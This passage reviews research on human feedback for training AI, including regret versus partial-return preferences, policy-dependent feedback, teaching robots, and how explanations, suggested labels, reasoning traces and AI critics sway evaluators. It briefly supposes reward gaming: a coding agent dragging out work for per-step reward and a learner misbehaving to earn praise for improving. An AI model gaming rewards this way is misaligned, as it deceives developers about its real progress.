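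Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suggest that this may be why people trained on regret gave the partial-return algorithm good data. They didn't test the idea, and there is a reason to doubt it. Their algorithm could learn only a fixed score for each feature of the game, such as a coin or a sheep, not a separate score for each move. As in the two-path example, an algorithm with this limit may just learn that coins are bad.

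The other failure was that regret training did not raise conformity in the spaceship game, while partial-return training did. The researchers suspect fatigue, because people had to learn a difficult calculation and then a second game. People trained on regret reported more difficulty focusing, with an average of 2.4 on a seven-point scale where 1 meant very easy, compared with 1.2 for people trained on partial return. They also rated their ability to work out regret at 4.6, while the other group rated their ability to work out partial return at 6.0.

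Fatigue is probably only part of the explanation. A rating of 2.4 is still close to "very easy", and people may have been less confident simply because regret is hard to calculate in an unfamiliar game. The control group also already chose by regret 73% of the time, nearly as often as people trained on regret had in the original game, so the lesson may have had little room to raise that figure. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suggest teaching people to judge regret by intuition instead of arithmetic, which would be easier and closer to what they do anyway.

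In the spaceship game, the regret algorithm learned better rewards from the trained group, even though conformity hadn't improved. The researchers judged reward quality by comparing performance curves, without a statistical test, and each curve depended on about ten people's choices, so some of these differences may be due to chance. But a developer who checked only whether evaluators were following the rule would have approved the lesson that made the rewards worse and rejected one that may have improved them.

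### Expressing values or changing them

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues claim not to change people's values, but they can't easily check this because the participants judged by assigned points. The participants did have opinions about the rules, though. On a scale from 1 ("always disagreed") to 7 ("always agreed"), people trained on regret rated their agreement with the rule at 6.3 on average, while people trained on partial return rated theirs at 4.2.

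Many people in the partial-return group therefore seem to have given some answers they thought were wrong. This fits the claim that their values hadn't changed, since you can report which path has the higher score without thinking it's the better path. But such an answer is more a calculation than a preference, and people can calculate only if they know how many points everything is worth. Participants could do this even in the spaceship game, because the researchers had taught them its points. An evaluator comparing two logs of an AI agent's work has no list of points, and if one existed, the developer could give it to the AI directly.

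A better test would let people bring their own values, for instance by asking them to compare walking routes through a city that differ in length, scenery and crowds. Partial return and regret rank complete routes the same way if the routes start in the same place and have predictable results. A lesson that changes only how people express their values should therefore change their choices between fragments of routes, but not between complete routes. If someone starts to prefer different complete routes after the lesson, more has changed than the rule they use to compare them.

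Researchers could also teach half the participants partial return and the other half regret, then analyse each half's choices with the algorithm that matches its lesson. If the lessons didn't change people's values, both halves should appear to give scenery about the same weight relative to speed, on average. The clips would need to end at different points, or the partial-return algorithm might fail for the same reasons it did in the delivery game.

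### Fitting the algorithm to people

Changing the algorithm avoids most of these difficulties. Evaluators don't need a lesson, they can give answers they agree with, and developers can reuse choices they have already collected. In the delivery game, untrained people followed regret 69% of the time. Training people on partial return made them follow it more often, but still only 76% of the time, and judging by the pay rates, it seems to have doubled the session from about 15 minutes to 30. The comparison is less clear in the spaceship game. Trained people followed partial return 86% of the time, while untrained people followed regret 73% of the time, but by cross-entropy loss, regret fit the untrained people's choices better than partial return fit the trained people's.

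The main objection to a regret algorithm is the amount of computation it needs. Regret depends on the best possible behaviour, which depends on the rewards that the algorithm is still trying to learn. Each time its estimate of the rewards changes, it has to work out the best behaviour again. In the delivery game, the researchers calculated in advance how a set of example policies would behave, then used the best of them as an approximation. Knox and colleagues say that doing something similar for a language model remains a research challenge. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues point to a method that needs less computation, contrastive preference learning, which learns a policy from regret-based choices without learning rewards first.

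A regret algorithm also assumes that evaluators can recognise the best decision, which is difficult in an unfamiliar task. Other researchers have looked for rules that demand less. *SP3O* (2026) proposes one that lies between partial return and regret and requires evaluators to understand only how events unfold under the policy they are judging. Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, propose that people add what they expect to happen after the clip to the rewards within it:

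$$\text{bootstrapped return} = \sum_t r_t + V(s_{\text{end}})$$

Here V is the person's own estimate of what will follow, which may be wrong. Marklund and Van Roy show that an algorithm can still infer people's goals from such choices, whatever their beliefs. An algorithm that ignores those expectations may treat a clip's final position as valuable in itself, when the evaluator liked it only because it was near the destination. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025), which uses the same formula, is named after this kind of confusion.

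Adapting the algorithm is therefore the better default where practical. Teaching people a rule makes more sense when the algorithm is hard to replace, or when the developer wants several kinds of information. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues give the example of a lottery. An AI can learn from choices made by partial return that winning is better than losing, and from choices made by regret that buying the ticket was a mistake. It might need both facts, but evaluators who follow only their natural rule might supply only one.

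### Chatbots and long tasks

When an evaluator compares two chatbot replies, these rules usually agree. The algorithm treats each reply as a single action, and both replies start from the same prompt, so V* at the start cancels out. If the conversation ends after the reply, all three rules reduce to comparing the rewards for the two replies.

Partial return and regret can favor different replies if the conversation continues. Suppose someone asks whether two medicines are safe together. One reply gives a general answer, and another asks about the doses first. An evaluator using partial return may prefer the general answer because it is useful immediately, while one using regret may prefer the question because it leads to safer advice. Knox and colleagues point out that standard training works with either interpretation. It teaches the chatbot to give the highest-scoring reply at each turn,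 without adding up scores across turns, so the score can include an evaluator's foresight. Training evaluators to follow partial return could therefore make the chatbot worse, because they would stop rewarding replies whose benefits come later.

The interpretation matters more if developers train an agent on its total score over many steps. For example, two logs might each show a coding agent's first 20 steps. In one, the agent has made a quick change that passes one of three tests. In the other, it has passed none but has found the cause of the bug. The quick change scores higher on partial return, but the diagnosis scores better on regret if it makes a full repair more likely. The unknown constant could also become a problem again, because an agent that decides when to stop could learn to drag out its work if every extra step earned a little reward.

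*A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) applies regret to language models that reason in steps. Kim, Cho and colleagues argue that people judge unfinished reasoning by imagining where it will lead and what the model could have done instead. Their method, RePO, modifies direct preference optimization (DPO) to account for how the model that produced an answer was likely to continue. On AlpacaEval 2, a test of chatbot answers, a 4-billion-parameter model trained with RePO had a length-adjusted win rate of 55%, compared with 33% for DPO.

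Regret may not be the reason for the improvement. KTO, which is based on a different theory of human judgment, reached 52% on the same test and beat RePO on Arena-Hard by 64% to 60%. Kim and colleagues also used synthetic preference data for the chatbot tests, and for mathematics they labelled correct solutions as preferred. Their results show that RePO can train language models well, but they provide little evidence about how human evaluators judge unfinished reasoning.

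The standard regret formula also assumes that the AI will make perfect decisions after the clip ends. Dandekar and colleagues replace this assumption with the evaluator's belief about the AI's ability. They tested the change with simulated evaluators and an AI crossing a grid beside dangerous cliffs. When the AI never acted at random, its average score was 7.9 with labels from evaluators who assumed perfect decisions and 3.5 with labels from evaluators who assumed random actions half the time. When the AI did act at random half the time, assuming perfect decisions led to a worse score (−8.5 compared with −7.4) because the labels encouraged the AI to walk too close to the edge. Accurate beliefs weren't always best, though, since an AI that acted at random a tenth of the time did better when evaluators assumed perfect decisions than when they assumed its true error rate.

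## Seeing what the AI has learned so far

An evaluator's beliefs about an AI can be right at the start of training and wrong a week later, because training changes the AI. The most useful correction changes too. Yuan, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Iterative Teacher-Aware Learning*, measure how much an example helps by how much closer it brings the learner's internal settings to the right ones. For a single setting w with a target w*, a correction that changes the setting by c brings

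$$\text{progress} = (w^* - w)^2 - (w^* - w - c)^2$$

Suppose a robot grips jars with a force of 4 when it needs 10, and progress is measured as the drop in squared error. A correction that adds 4 raises the force to 8, so progress is 36 − 4 = 32. Once the robot grips with a force of 9, the same correction raises it to 13, and progress is 1 − 9 = −8. The teacher therefore needs to know the robot's current grip force to choose corrections well. Yuan and colleagues' simulated teacher can approximate the best choice without access to the learner's settings, as long as it receives the learner's current prediction for each candidate example.

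People who rate an AI's behaviour usually don't choose the examples, but their view of the AI's current ability still affects their judgments.

### One step, praised or criticised

In *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2017), MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues asked online workers to train a virtual dog to reach a yellow square quickly without crossing green ones. They told each person that the dog was already "bad", "alright" or "good" at this, and showed examples of each. Bad dogs walked straight through the green squares, alright dogs took a needlessly long route around them, and good dogs took the shortest safe route.

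After every step, people gave feedback by moving a slider between −50 and 50, with labels that ranged from a mild electric shock to treats. The dog followed a script and learned nothing. For two rounds it behaved as badly or as well as people had been led to expect. In the third, every dog took the alright route, and the researchers compared the feedback people gave on the first step.

| Dog's earlier behaviour | Mean feedback | Median feedback |
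|---|---|---|
| Bad | +9.8 | +24 |
| Alright | −18.3 | −23.5 |
| Good | −10.8 | −18 |

People who had seen a bad dog praised the same step that everyone else criticised. The difference between this group and each of the others was statistically significant. MacGlashan and colleagues call such feedback policy-dependent, because it depends on the AI's usual behaviour as well as on the action.

The alright dog got the lowest average score of all when it took the alright route again, even though it did no worse than before. If people had only been comparing the dog with its past self, its score would have been near zero. They may have been annoyed that it had ignored two rounds of feedback, or they may also have been comparing its route with the best one.

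The experiment also can't separate the effect of the researchers' description from the effect of the two rounds people watched. But it raises the possibility that two groups of evaluators will score the same answer differently if a developer tells one group that the chatbot is a weak early version and the other that it is the company's best.

### Feedback as a comparison with current behaviour

Many algorithms assume that the feedback an action receives doesn't depend on what the AI usually does. TAMER, for example, uses all the feedback so far to estimate the score a trainer would give each action, and picks the action with the highest estimate. If a trainer praises an acceptable route at first and criticises it later, TAMER blends the two into one score, as though the trainer had been inconsistent.

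Even steady approval can lead a robot to abandon a correct action. MacGlashan and colleagues used TAMER to train a wheeled robot to stay still when it saw a ball and to move forward when it saw a cylinder. They taught it to stay still by giving many rewards in quick succession, which added up to a large score. When both objects were present, the robot correctly stayed still. They rewarded it once, and it drove forward. The single reward was much smaller than the earlier total, so it lowered the robot's estimate of the reward for staying below its estimate for moving.

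Treating feedback as a reward to collect, as ordinary reinforcement learning does, creates a different problem. A dog that is praised for improving could earn more praise by misbehaving and then improving again. MacGlashan and colleagues cite earlier research in which such loops of positive reward led to unintended behaviour.

Their own method, COACH, treats feedback as an estimate of what reinforcement learning researchers call the advantage:

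$$A^{\pi}(s,a) = Q^{\pi}(s,a) - V^{\pi}(s)$$

V^π(s) is the expected total reward from situation s if the AI behaves as usual, and Q^π(s, a) is the expected total if it first takes action a and then behaves as usual. Unlike regret, which compares an action with the best one available, the advantage compares it with the AI's current behavior.

Suppose the bad route is worth 0, the alright route 6 and the good route 10. For a dog that always takes the bad route, the alright route has an advantage of 6. If the dog starts taking the alright route half the time, its usual result rises to 3 and the advantage falls to 3. Once the dog always takes the alright route, the advantage is 0. For a dog that always takes the good route, the alright route's advantage is −4. Trainers who follow this pattern can praise a small improvement, stop once it is established, and later criticise the same behaviour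 to get something better.

COACH makes an action more likely after positive feedback and less likely after negative feedback, and changes nothing when the trainer is silent. If the feedback matches the advantage on average, the AI's behaviour settles at a point where no small change would improve it. The trainer needs to know how the AI currently behaves, but not how COACH works. A trainer who thinks the dog still takes the bad route, when it has learned the good one, would give the alright route +6 instead of −4 and so teach the dog to take a longer route.

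The researchers used COACH to train the wheeled robot in five behaviours, such as following a ball, each in under two minutes. With TAMER, it learned only the three simpler ones. However, the trainer was one of the researchers and knew which strategies COACH was built to use, so the test is weak evidence of how well it works for novices. *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*, a survey by Zhang, Torabi and colleagues (2021), adds that no single way of interpreting feedback is right for everyone, because some trainers mostly reward good actions and others mostly punish bad ones. Instructions can also change what feedback means. In one experiment, researchers changed what trainers meant by silence by telling them how the AI would interpret it.

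Policy-dependence matters less for the comparisons used to train most chatbots. When two replies answer the same prompt, V^π cancels out, just as V* does, so evaluators' expectations shouldn't change which reply they prefer. But expectations can affect ratings of single replies. A user might give a thumbs-up to a mediocre answer because the chatbot usually does worse, then withhold it from the same answer a year later, after the chatbot has improved.

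### Showing novices what a robot has learned

In Sena and Howard (2019), *Quantifying Teaching Behaviour in Robot Learning from Demonstration*, people taught a robot by moving its arm through a task. They supplied examples instead of judging behaviour, but they faced a similar problem because they had to guess what the robot could already do. The researchers calculated each teacher's efficiency by dividing the share of the task the robot could do afterwards by the number of demonstrations. For example, a teacher whose seven demonstrations let the robot succeed from 94% of its starting positions has an efficiency of 13.4%.

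In the first experiment, 30 people with no background in robotics or machine learning taught a small robot to get through a flat maze from anywhere in a starting area. Each person taught it under three conditions. In one, they got no feedback. In another, after every demonstration, a screen showed the robot's planned path from each of 140 starting points, in green if it would succeed and red if it would fail. In the third, they had the screen and rules for choosing the next demonstration, such as working near the largest group of red paths.

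Median efficiency was 7.6% without feedback, 13.4% with the screen, and 14% with the screen and the rules. Sena and Howard call this an improvement of about 180%, but 13.4 is about 1.8 times 7.6, an increase of 76%. The rules made no significant difference once people could see the paths. Without feedback, most people stopped too early, and only seven taught the robot reasonably well. With the screen, everyone came close to teaching it the whole task.

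A screen can't show everything a robot might do in a more complicated task, so the second experiment tested smaller samples of behaviour. The researchers recruited 36 people at a plant nursery and asked them to teach a robot arm to remove plants from a tray of 100. They split the participants into four groups of nine, and each person taught the robot from scratch three times, for up to 15 minutes each.

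| What the robot did during teaching | Mean efficiency | Demonstrations that added little | Plants the robot still couldn't handle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 12.8% | 54 | 499 |
| Repeated the plant it had just been shown | 13.9% | 51 | 619 |
| Attempted plants the teacher chose | 15.3% | 39 | 485 |
| Attempted the four corner plants and the centre one | 23.5% | 6 | 827 |

Only the fixed set of five tests clearly helped. Repeating the last plant showed whether the robot could copy, but not whether it could generalize. People who chose their own tests could have picked the same five plants, but they apparently didn't know what to look for, even though they worked with plants for a living. By the third session, the fixed-test group had reached 27%, while the other groups remained between 11% and 14%. Practice alone therefore didn't help much, so it probably doesn't explain the gains in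 the maze.

The last column shows that the robots in the most efficient group failed on the most plants overall, even though they learned more from each demonstration. Each attempt took about 25 seconds, so five tests added about two minutes to every demonstration, and people may have run out of time or stopped too soon. A developer who pays for each demonstration would choose the fixed tests, but one who needs a robot that can clear the whole tray after 15 minutes of teaching might not. Repeating the last plant also had a benefit that the efficiency measure doesn't include: nobody in that group demonstrated the wrong plant by mistake.

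### When the display is hard to read

In *Nonverbal Robot Feedback for Human Teachers*, Huang, Huang and colleagues (2019) tried to give teachers similar information without interrupting them. Their learner had to sort objects into three bins. Each time the teacher picked an object, the learner indicated where it expected the object to go, much as a student might glance at the answer.

The first simulated teachers knew exactly how the learner updated its beliefs, but not what it believed at the start or which features it could consider. Without feedback, these teachers badly overestimated how much it had learned. Knowing the learning rule wasn't enough, because the same lesson has different effects on learners that start with different beliefs.

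The researchers then asked 87 people online to teach a virtual learner, first without seeing its guesses and then while seeing them. Objects near the bins belonged in the closest bin, and objects farther away belonged in the bin of the same shape. Some learners started with no preference among the possible rules. Others started out strongly favoring the rule that everything went in the closest bin, and a third kind couldn't take shape into account.

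Showing teachers the learner's guesses improved its learning only when it had started with the mistaken belief. Teachers could see that it was getting the outer objects wrong, and gave it more examples of those. The guesses made no difference to how well learners without a preference did. Learners that couldn't use shape did worse when teachers saw their guesses, because the teachers kept giving them examples of a rule they could never learn. But those teachers ended up with a more accurate view of what the learner could do, which would help a developer decide whether to collect more feedback or change the model. Everyone taught without the guesses first, so practice may have contributed to the improvement, although it would be odd for practice to help with only one kind of learner.

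In a smaller study, 17 students taught a real robot that showed its guess by looking at a bin. The researchers didn't explain the gaze. Nine students worked out what it meant, and they taught better with it than without it. The other eight thought the robot was watching the object or nodding, and they didn't improve. A one-sentence briefing might have helped them, though the study didn't test one.

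### Instructions for teaching

Teachers can also follow a set procedure. In *Optimality of Human Teachers for Robot Learners* (2010), Cakmak and Thomaz had 24 people teach a robot that a "house" is a pink triangle on top of a square. Each example was a pair of paper shapes that varied in colour, form and size, so six features might matter. After one example of a house, 64 rules were still possible, because each feature either mattered or didn't.

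The best second example is another house with every irrelevant feature changed, which leaves only 2³ = 8 rules. The teacher then shows three things that aren't houses, each with one relevant feature changed. Each halves the number of rules, so one remains after five examples in total. People who got no advice needed two to three times as many, and most stopped before the robot had identified the rule exactly. Only two of the 24 changed every irrelevant feature at once.

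In a second experiment, the researchers gave some people this strategy for teaching the robot, Simon, in three plain steps, beginning with "First, show Simon an example of ice-cream". People who followed the strategy taught much faster. Cakmak and Thomaz (2014) later found in *Eliciting good teaching from humans for machine learners* that such guidance substantially improved teaching in three kinds of problem. Some of the guidance was only a rule of thumb, such as choosing borderline examples.

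These lessons succeeded, which supports the premise that a little teaching can improve feedback. But they give people instructions without explaining why they work, and they depend on someone else having analysed the learner. The house recipe assumes a robot that starts with no preferences and can use all six features. Someone who followed it perfectly with Huang and colleagues' shape-blind learner would fail, and couldn't tell without a display. Such recipes are also less useful to chatbot evaluators, who rarely choose what they compare.

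### Did the feedback help?

People who correct an AI may assume that it improves as a result. In *Assessing Policy Updates* (Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat, 2025), 280 people watched an agent move around a grid, where it could collect coloured balls for points or fall into lava. They knew how many points everything was worth and had practised the game themselves. In each of five rounds, they corrected the agent's moves, and the computer proposed switching to another ready-made policy that fitted their corrections better. The researchers warned them that switching could make the agent worse.

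One group was only told that the agent had been updated. The other groups compared the old and new agents side by side and could reject the update. They saw both agents on the grid they had just corrected, a random grid, or the grid where the two agents' scores differed most.

When an update made the agent worse on average across 18 grids, people who saw the same grid again rejected the update 42% of the time, while those who saw the contrasting grid rejected it 73% of the time. The contrast group also ended up with better agents than the random-grid group. Yet people who saw the same grid felt they saw more clearly how their feedback had changed the agent, so a developer who relied on satisfaction ratings could easily choose the less useful display.

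Solomon and colleagues attribute the accepted failures to a belief that feedback always helps. That belief is probably part of the explanation, but people who always held it would have accepted every update. The same-grid group may also have been misled by what they saw. In the group that couldn't reject updates, 74% of updates improved the agent's score on the grid people had corrected, but only 65% improved it overall. People who see an agent improve on the only grid they can check have good reason to accept the update. The warning didn't solve the problem by itself. Because everyone received it, the study can't show whether it helped.

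The contrasting grid is harder to use outside a game, because the researchers picked it by comparing the agents' true scores. A chatbot developer doesn't have true scores. They could instead look for prompts on which the old and new versions give very different answers, and ask evaluators which answers they prefer. These prompts would show what had changed but would be a poor guide to the chatbot's overall ability.

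### Understanding how it learns and seeing what it has learned

Someone can understand how an AI learns without knowing what it has learned, as with Huang and colleagues' simulated teachers. The people in the maze experiment, by contrast, could see exactly where the robot would fail but knew almost nothing about the statistical model that produced its paths. Sena and Howard conclude that people learned which demonstrations the robot needed "without necessarily understanding how learning is taking place".

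General technical knowledge may not help much either. For *When Teaching A Robot, People Employ Different Feedback Strategies* (2025), Georgiou, Wang and colleagues asked 36 people to score a robot's attempts at a card game from 1 to 10, and told them the robot wouldn't adapt during the session. The researchers then estimated each person's scoring rule and used it to train a separate neural network. The networks' final accuracy ranged from 3% to 100%, although all the scoring rules seemed reasonable. People who said they knew machine learning, AI or the game didn't produce significantly better networks. The groups were small, and the researchers didn't teach anyone about the algorithm, so a specific lesson might still have helped.

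These results suggest that people don't have to understand an AI before their feedback is useful. Novices taught the maze robot well after a short introduction, and a few did so without seeing its progress. More plausibly, people need to know enough to interpret what the AI shows them, but only to benefit from the display, since the students who misread the robot's gaze still taught it something.

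Showing what the AI has learned is harder with language models because a chatbot learns too much to fit on one screen. It is also unclear how often developers show evaluators how their ratings have changed the model. Developers train on thousands of ratings together, so evaluators couldn't see the effect of a single one. But developers could show them how the latest version answers a fixed set of prompts, as the nursery robot did with its five plants. Evaluators who had spent a month marking down long answers could then see whether the chatbot was still too wordy or had begun to leave out things that users needed.

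## Explanations and AI assistance during judging

Evaluators can forget what they were taught, but a tool can show them similar information when they need it. Lai and colleagues' AI, for example, coloured the informative words in hotel reviews. If such tools worked well in general, developers could skip much of the teaching. But a tool that shows evaluators an AI's verdict can also lead them to agree with it when it is wrong, and their feedback then repeats the AI's mistakes instead of correcting them.

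### Feature importance

One way to explain a prediction is to list the facts that went into it and how much each one counted, which researchers call feature importance. It is easy to calculate for logistic regression, which uses the same formula that turns reward gaps into probabilities. The model multiplies each fact x by a coefficient w that it has learned, and adds the results to a starting value b, the "base chance":

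$$\text{importance}_i = w_i x_i \qquad\qquad P = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(b + \sum_i w_i x_i)}}$$

Suppose a model predicts whether someone earns more than $80,000 a year. The coefficients here are invented.

| Fact about the person | Value × coefficient | Importance |
|---|---|---|
| 16 years of schooling | 16 × 0.10 | +1.6 |
| 50-hour working week | 50 × 0.02 | +1.0 |
| Unmarried | 1 × −0.6 | −0.6 |
| Base chance | | −3.0 |
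| Total | | −1.0 |

A total of −1 gives a 27% chance of a high income, so the model predicts a low one. Someone who overlooked the base chance would get a total of +2, or an 88% chance, and might think the prediction contradicted the reasons given for it.

Ghai, Liao and colleagues (2020), in *Explainable Active Learning (XAL)*, tested bar charts of this kind on people labelling incomes. In active learning, people label the cases where the model's predictions are least certain, so that it can learn from fewer labels. The study had three groups of 12 people. The first saw only a person's profile, the second also saw the model's prediction, and the third saw the profile and prediction with a chart of the five most important facts and the base chance. Everyone first did 20 practice cases with the correct answers and got a sheet of income statistics, so the experiment tested the effect of adding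 explanations to a lesson.

Each person then labelled 20 cases for a model that had barely started learning and 20 for one that had learned from about 200 correct labels.

| | Profile only | With prediction | With prediction and explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct labels, early model | 67% | 62% | 63% |
| Correct labels, late model | 54% | 59% | 55% |
| Labels matching the prediction, early model | 55% | 58% | 63% |
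| Labels matching the prediction, late model | 48% | 56% | 60% |
| Gain in the early model's accuracy | 13.7 points | 11.7 points | 11.8 points |

The models improved by about the same amount in all three groups. The late model hardly improved, partly because the cases it was still uncertain about were hard for people too.

These averages seem to combine two opposite effects. Compared with seeing only the prediction, seeing explanations improved the labels of people who had done well during practice and worsened the labels of people who had done badly (p = .03). The second group also accepted more wrong predictions, which Ghai and colleagues attribute to anchoring, the pull of a judgment toward an answer seen beforehand. This makes sense, because you need to know something about incomes to see what is wrong with a chart. One participant objected that long hours matter less in farming and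 fishing. Someone who didn't know that would see only that the prediction came with reasons.

But the evidence for this is weak. Splitting 12 people by their practice scores leaves about six in each half, and 20 practice cases are a rough measure of what someone knows. The researchers also tested several personal traits against several outcomes, which makes it more likely that some results arose by chance.

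People who saw explanations trusted the late model more than the early one, with average ratings of 3.0 and 2.4 out of 5. The late model was also more accurate (80% compared with 64%). Trust hardly changed among people who saw only profiles. Explanations could therefore help evaluators decide when a model needs no more labels.

Explanations also led to more varied comments. People who saw only the prediction mostly wrote about the person's job, while those who saw the chart commented on many facts, and in 81 comments they asked for a fact to count more or less. But the model learned only from the labels, so these comments couldn't improve it. A developer could act on such requests by letting people change the importance of each fact directly, as Kulesza and colleagues' email program did with words.

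A chart with a few bars can't describe a language model with billions of coefficients. A chatbot's explanations are more text from the same model, and people evaluating chatbots usually see suggested answers, arguments or links.

### Suggested labels

Developers can speed up labelling by having an AI suggest each label for a person to approve. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) tested this on 200 quotations from New Yorkers' conversations about COVID-19 and vaccines. Five annotators read each quotation and chose from 20 themes, such as not wanting to catch the virus. Some worked alone and others saw themes suggested by GPT-4. The study involved 410 people across this and a second set of conversations.

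A majority of annotators chose 40% of GPT-4's labels when they worked without suggestions and between 81% and 87% when they saw the suggestions, depending on how the labels appeared on the screen. All five annotators chose 8% of the labels without suggestions and 38% when the interface had already highlighted them.

The extra agreement isn't evidence of better labels, because all five annotators had seen the same suggestions from GPT-4. GPT-4 also scored higher against these labels, with an average F1 score of 0.79, compared with 0.47 against labels from people who had worked alone. A developer who tested GPT-4 on these labels would be grading it partly against its own answers.

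Schroeder and colleagues also tested whether it matters if annotators know where suggestions come from. One group saw "Suggested tags" and another saw "Suggested tags from AI". The two groups found the suggestions about equally helpful, spent almost the same time on each quotation, and both adopted most of GPT-4's labels. Some people in the first group may have guessed that an AI was involved, but the result gives little reason to expect that labeling suggestions "from AI" will protect evaluators from anchoring.

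The suggestions also didn't save time. Annotators took 54 seconds per quotation without help and between 66 and 79 seconds with it, although some of the difference came from an extra question about how helpful the suggestions were. Annotators who got help felt they understood the task better, but they failed test questions about as often as those who didn't.

These quotations have no agreed correct labels, so GPT-4 may have identified themes that people missed. But the suggestions changed what someone would conclude from the conversations. Unassisted annotators applied the theme of basing vaccine decisions on data to four quotations, while annotators who saw suggestions in plain text applied it to 19. If evaluators are meant to speak for the public, a shift like that defeats the purpose of asking them, even if the new labels are defensible.

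In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 people to check greenhouse gas figures that an AI had supposedly copied from tables in company reports. The task had correct answers, and the researchers wrote the supposed AI suggestions themselves to control the errors. Everyone saw suggestions, so the study can't show how well people would have done alone, but it does test what makes them check more carefully.

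Half of the participants only had to mark wrong figures, while the other half also had to type in the correct ones. Those who had to type rejected fewer figures. They missed more errors but raised fewer false alarms, and their overall accuracy was slightly higher, at 68% compared with 66%. Beck and colleagues present the extra work as a danger because it discourages corrections, but their results fit equally well with people objecting only when they were fairly sure. Whether a developer should want that depends on whether a missed error does more harm than a false alarm.

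Attitudes to AI mattered more than the design of the task. About 1,200 of the participants had answered a survey on AI a week earlier, and those with more negative attitudes caught more errors and were more accurate overall, but also rejected more correct figures. This doesn't show that teaching scepticism would help, because four of the seven scored figures were wrong, which rewards suspicion. If an AI gets 95 figures out of 100 right, an evaluator who catches all five errors but rejects five correct figures makes as many mistakes as one who accepts everything.

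The researchers also varied whether the AI's first three suggestions were all correct or all wrong. This had no clear effect on how people judged the later ones, so briefly seeing an AI fail may do little to make evaluators more careful. Offering a bonus to the most accurate participants didn't help either.

### Explanations and sources

Chatbots usually give reasons for an answer and sometimes link to sources. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) separated the effects of reasons and sources. They picked yes/no questions that most people get wrong without help and gave 308 people eight each, along with replies from a fictional chatbot that was wrong half the time.

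| What the reply contained | People who accepted it when it was right | People who accepted it when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67% | 78% |
| Answer and explanation | 78% | 83% |
| Answer and sources | 73% | 68% |
| Answer, explanation and sources | 80% | 77% |

Explanations made people more likely to accept both right and wrong answers. Sources made them more likely to accept right answers and less likely to accept wrong ones. People accepted right answers more often than wrong ones only when replies had sources, and the gap was small.

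Most participants (189 of 308) never opened a link. When the chatbot was wrong, people were right 37% of the time if they had opened a source and 24% if they had been offered sources but opened none. Participants chose whether to click, so part of this difference may be because those who clicked were already paying more attention. Some participants treated missing links as a warning sign. That habit would make a chatbot that cites irrelevant pages seem more reliable, but the sources in this experiment were real and mostly accurate.

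Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. For example, one stated that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. People accepted the answers with self-contradictory explanations 70% of the time, although they could have refuted them with the numbers they were shown. They accepted wrong answers with consistent explanations 83% of the time. The contradictions arose by accident and in only three questions, so differences between the questions may explain some of the gap.

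### Showing the model's reasoning

Many recent models write out long reasoning before they answer. Whether this text reflects how the model reached its answer matters little to an evaluator who only has to judge the answer, because a false step is worth finding either way. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) tested whether such reasoning helps people who can't easily solve the problem themselves. The participants, five groups of 25 people who had finished high school, each judged eight answers to questions from a very difficult Indian engineering entrance exam. Half of the answers were wrong. The third column below is calculated from the other figures that the researchers report.

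| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Judgments that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61% | 53% | 54% |
| Full reasoning | 76% | 55% | 60% |
| Summary of the reasoning | 65% | 52% | 56% |
| Argument for the answer | 75% | 58% | 58% |
| Arguments for and against | 68% | 47% | 60% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that reasoning and one-sided arguments persuade people without informing them and increase "false trust", the share of accepted answers that are wrong. Their figures don't fit this well. Full reasoning led people to accept many more right answers and hardly any more wrong ones, and false trust was highest, at 47%, among people who saw only the answer. The figures better support their finding that arguments on both sides helped people reject wrong answers, which no other format clearly did. But each group made only about 200 judgments,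 so a difference of six or seven points in accuracy could easily be due to chance, and even the best groups weren't far above the 50% they would have scored by guessing.

The format people find clearest may not help them judge answers better. In *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?* (2025), participants found the full reasoning of DeepSeek R1, a Chinese reasoning model, harder to interpret than a summary. But when Palod and colleagues used the same model, people who read summaries judged its answers no better than those who read the full text.

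Lim, Shin and Hong (2026), in *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, found a sharper mismatch between what people like and what helps them. Their 50 participants read GPT-5's solutions, presented in six formats, to problems in arithmetic, general knowledge and logic. The researchers had planted a single error in some of the solutions, such as a miscalculation or a false assumption. Participants preferred solutions that began with a plan or split the problem into smaller ones, but they were better at finding errors in plain step-by-step reasoning. With the formats they preferred, they also reported more errors in correct reasoning, and they had high trust in the solutions but little willingness to check them. An orderly plan may make people think the solution has already been checked.

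### Critiques and fact-checks

In all of these experiments, evaluators had to find the errors themselves. A developer can instead train a second AI to look for errors and write a critique. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues at OpenAI did this for computer code in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024). Their critics found more bugs than contractors paid to review the code, and people preferred the AI's critique to a human one in 63% of cases involving naturally occurring errors. The critics also found hundreds of errors in ChatGPT training data that evaluators had rated "flawless", which suggests that evaluators can miss a lot when they work alone.

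The critics also sometimes reported bugs that didn't exist. Contractors working with a critic caught about as many real bugs as the critic did alone and reported fewer false ones, so the people contributed mainly by rejecting the critic's false reports.

A made-up example shows why the evaluator's own knowledge matters. Suppose 10 of 100 answers contain a serious error, and a critic flags nine of these along with 18 of the 90 good answers. An evaluator who believes every flag catches nine errors but wrongly rejects 18 good answers. A more knowledgeable evaluator might recognize 12 of the 18 false alarms but mistakenly dismiss one real error, thus catching eight errors and rejecting six good answers. Checking a particular complaint is easier than searching a whole answer for mistakes, but the evaluator still has to know enough to tell whether the complaint is true.

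Giving evaluators the same critique may also make their judgments less independent. In a tiny feasibility study in *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026), four people scored a research paper while working from the same AI critique of it. They gave the paper 5, 5, 5 and 6, while its original reviewers had given it 3, 6, 6 and 8.

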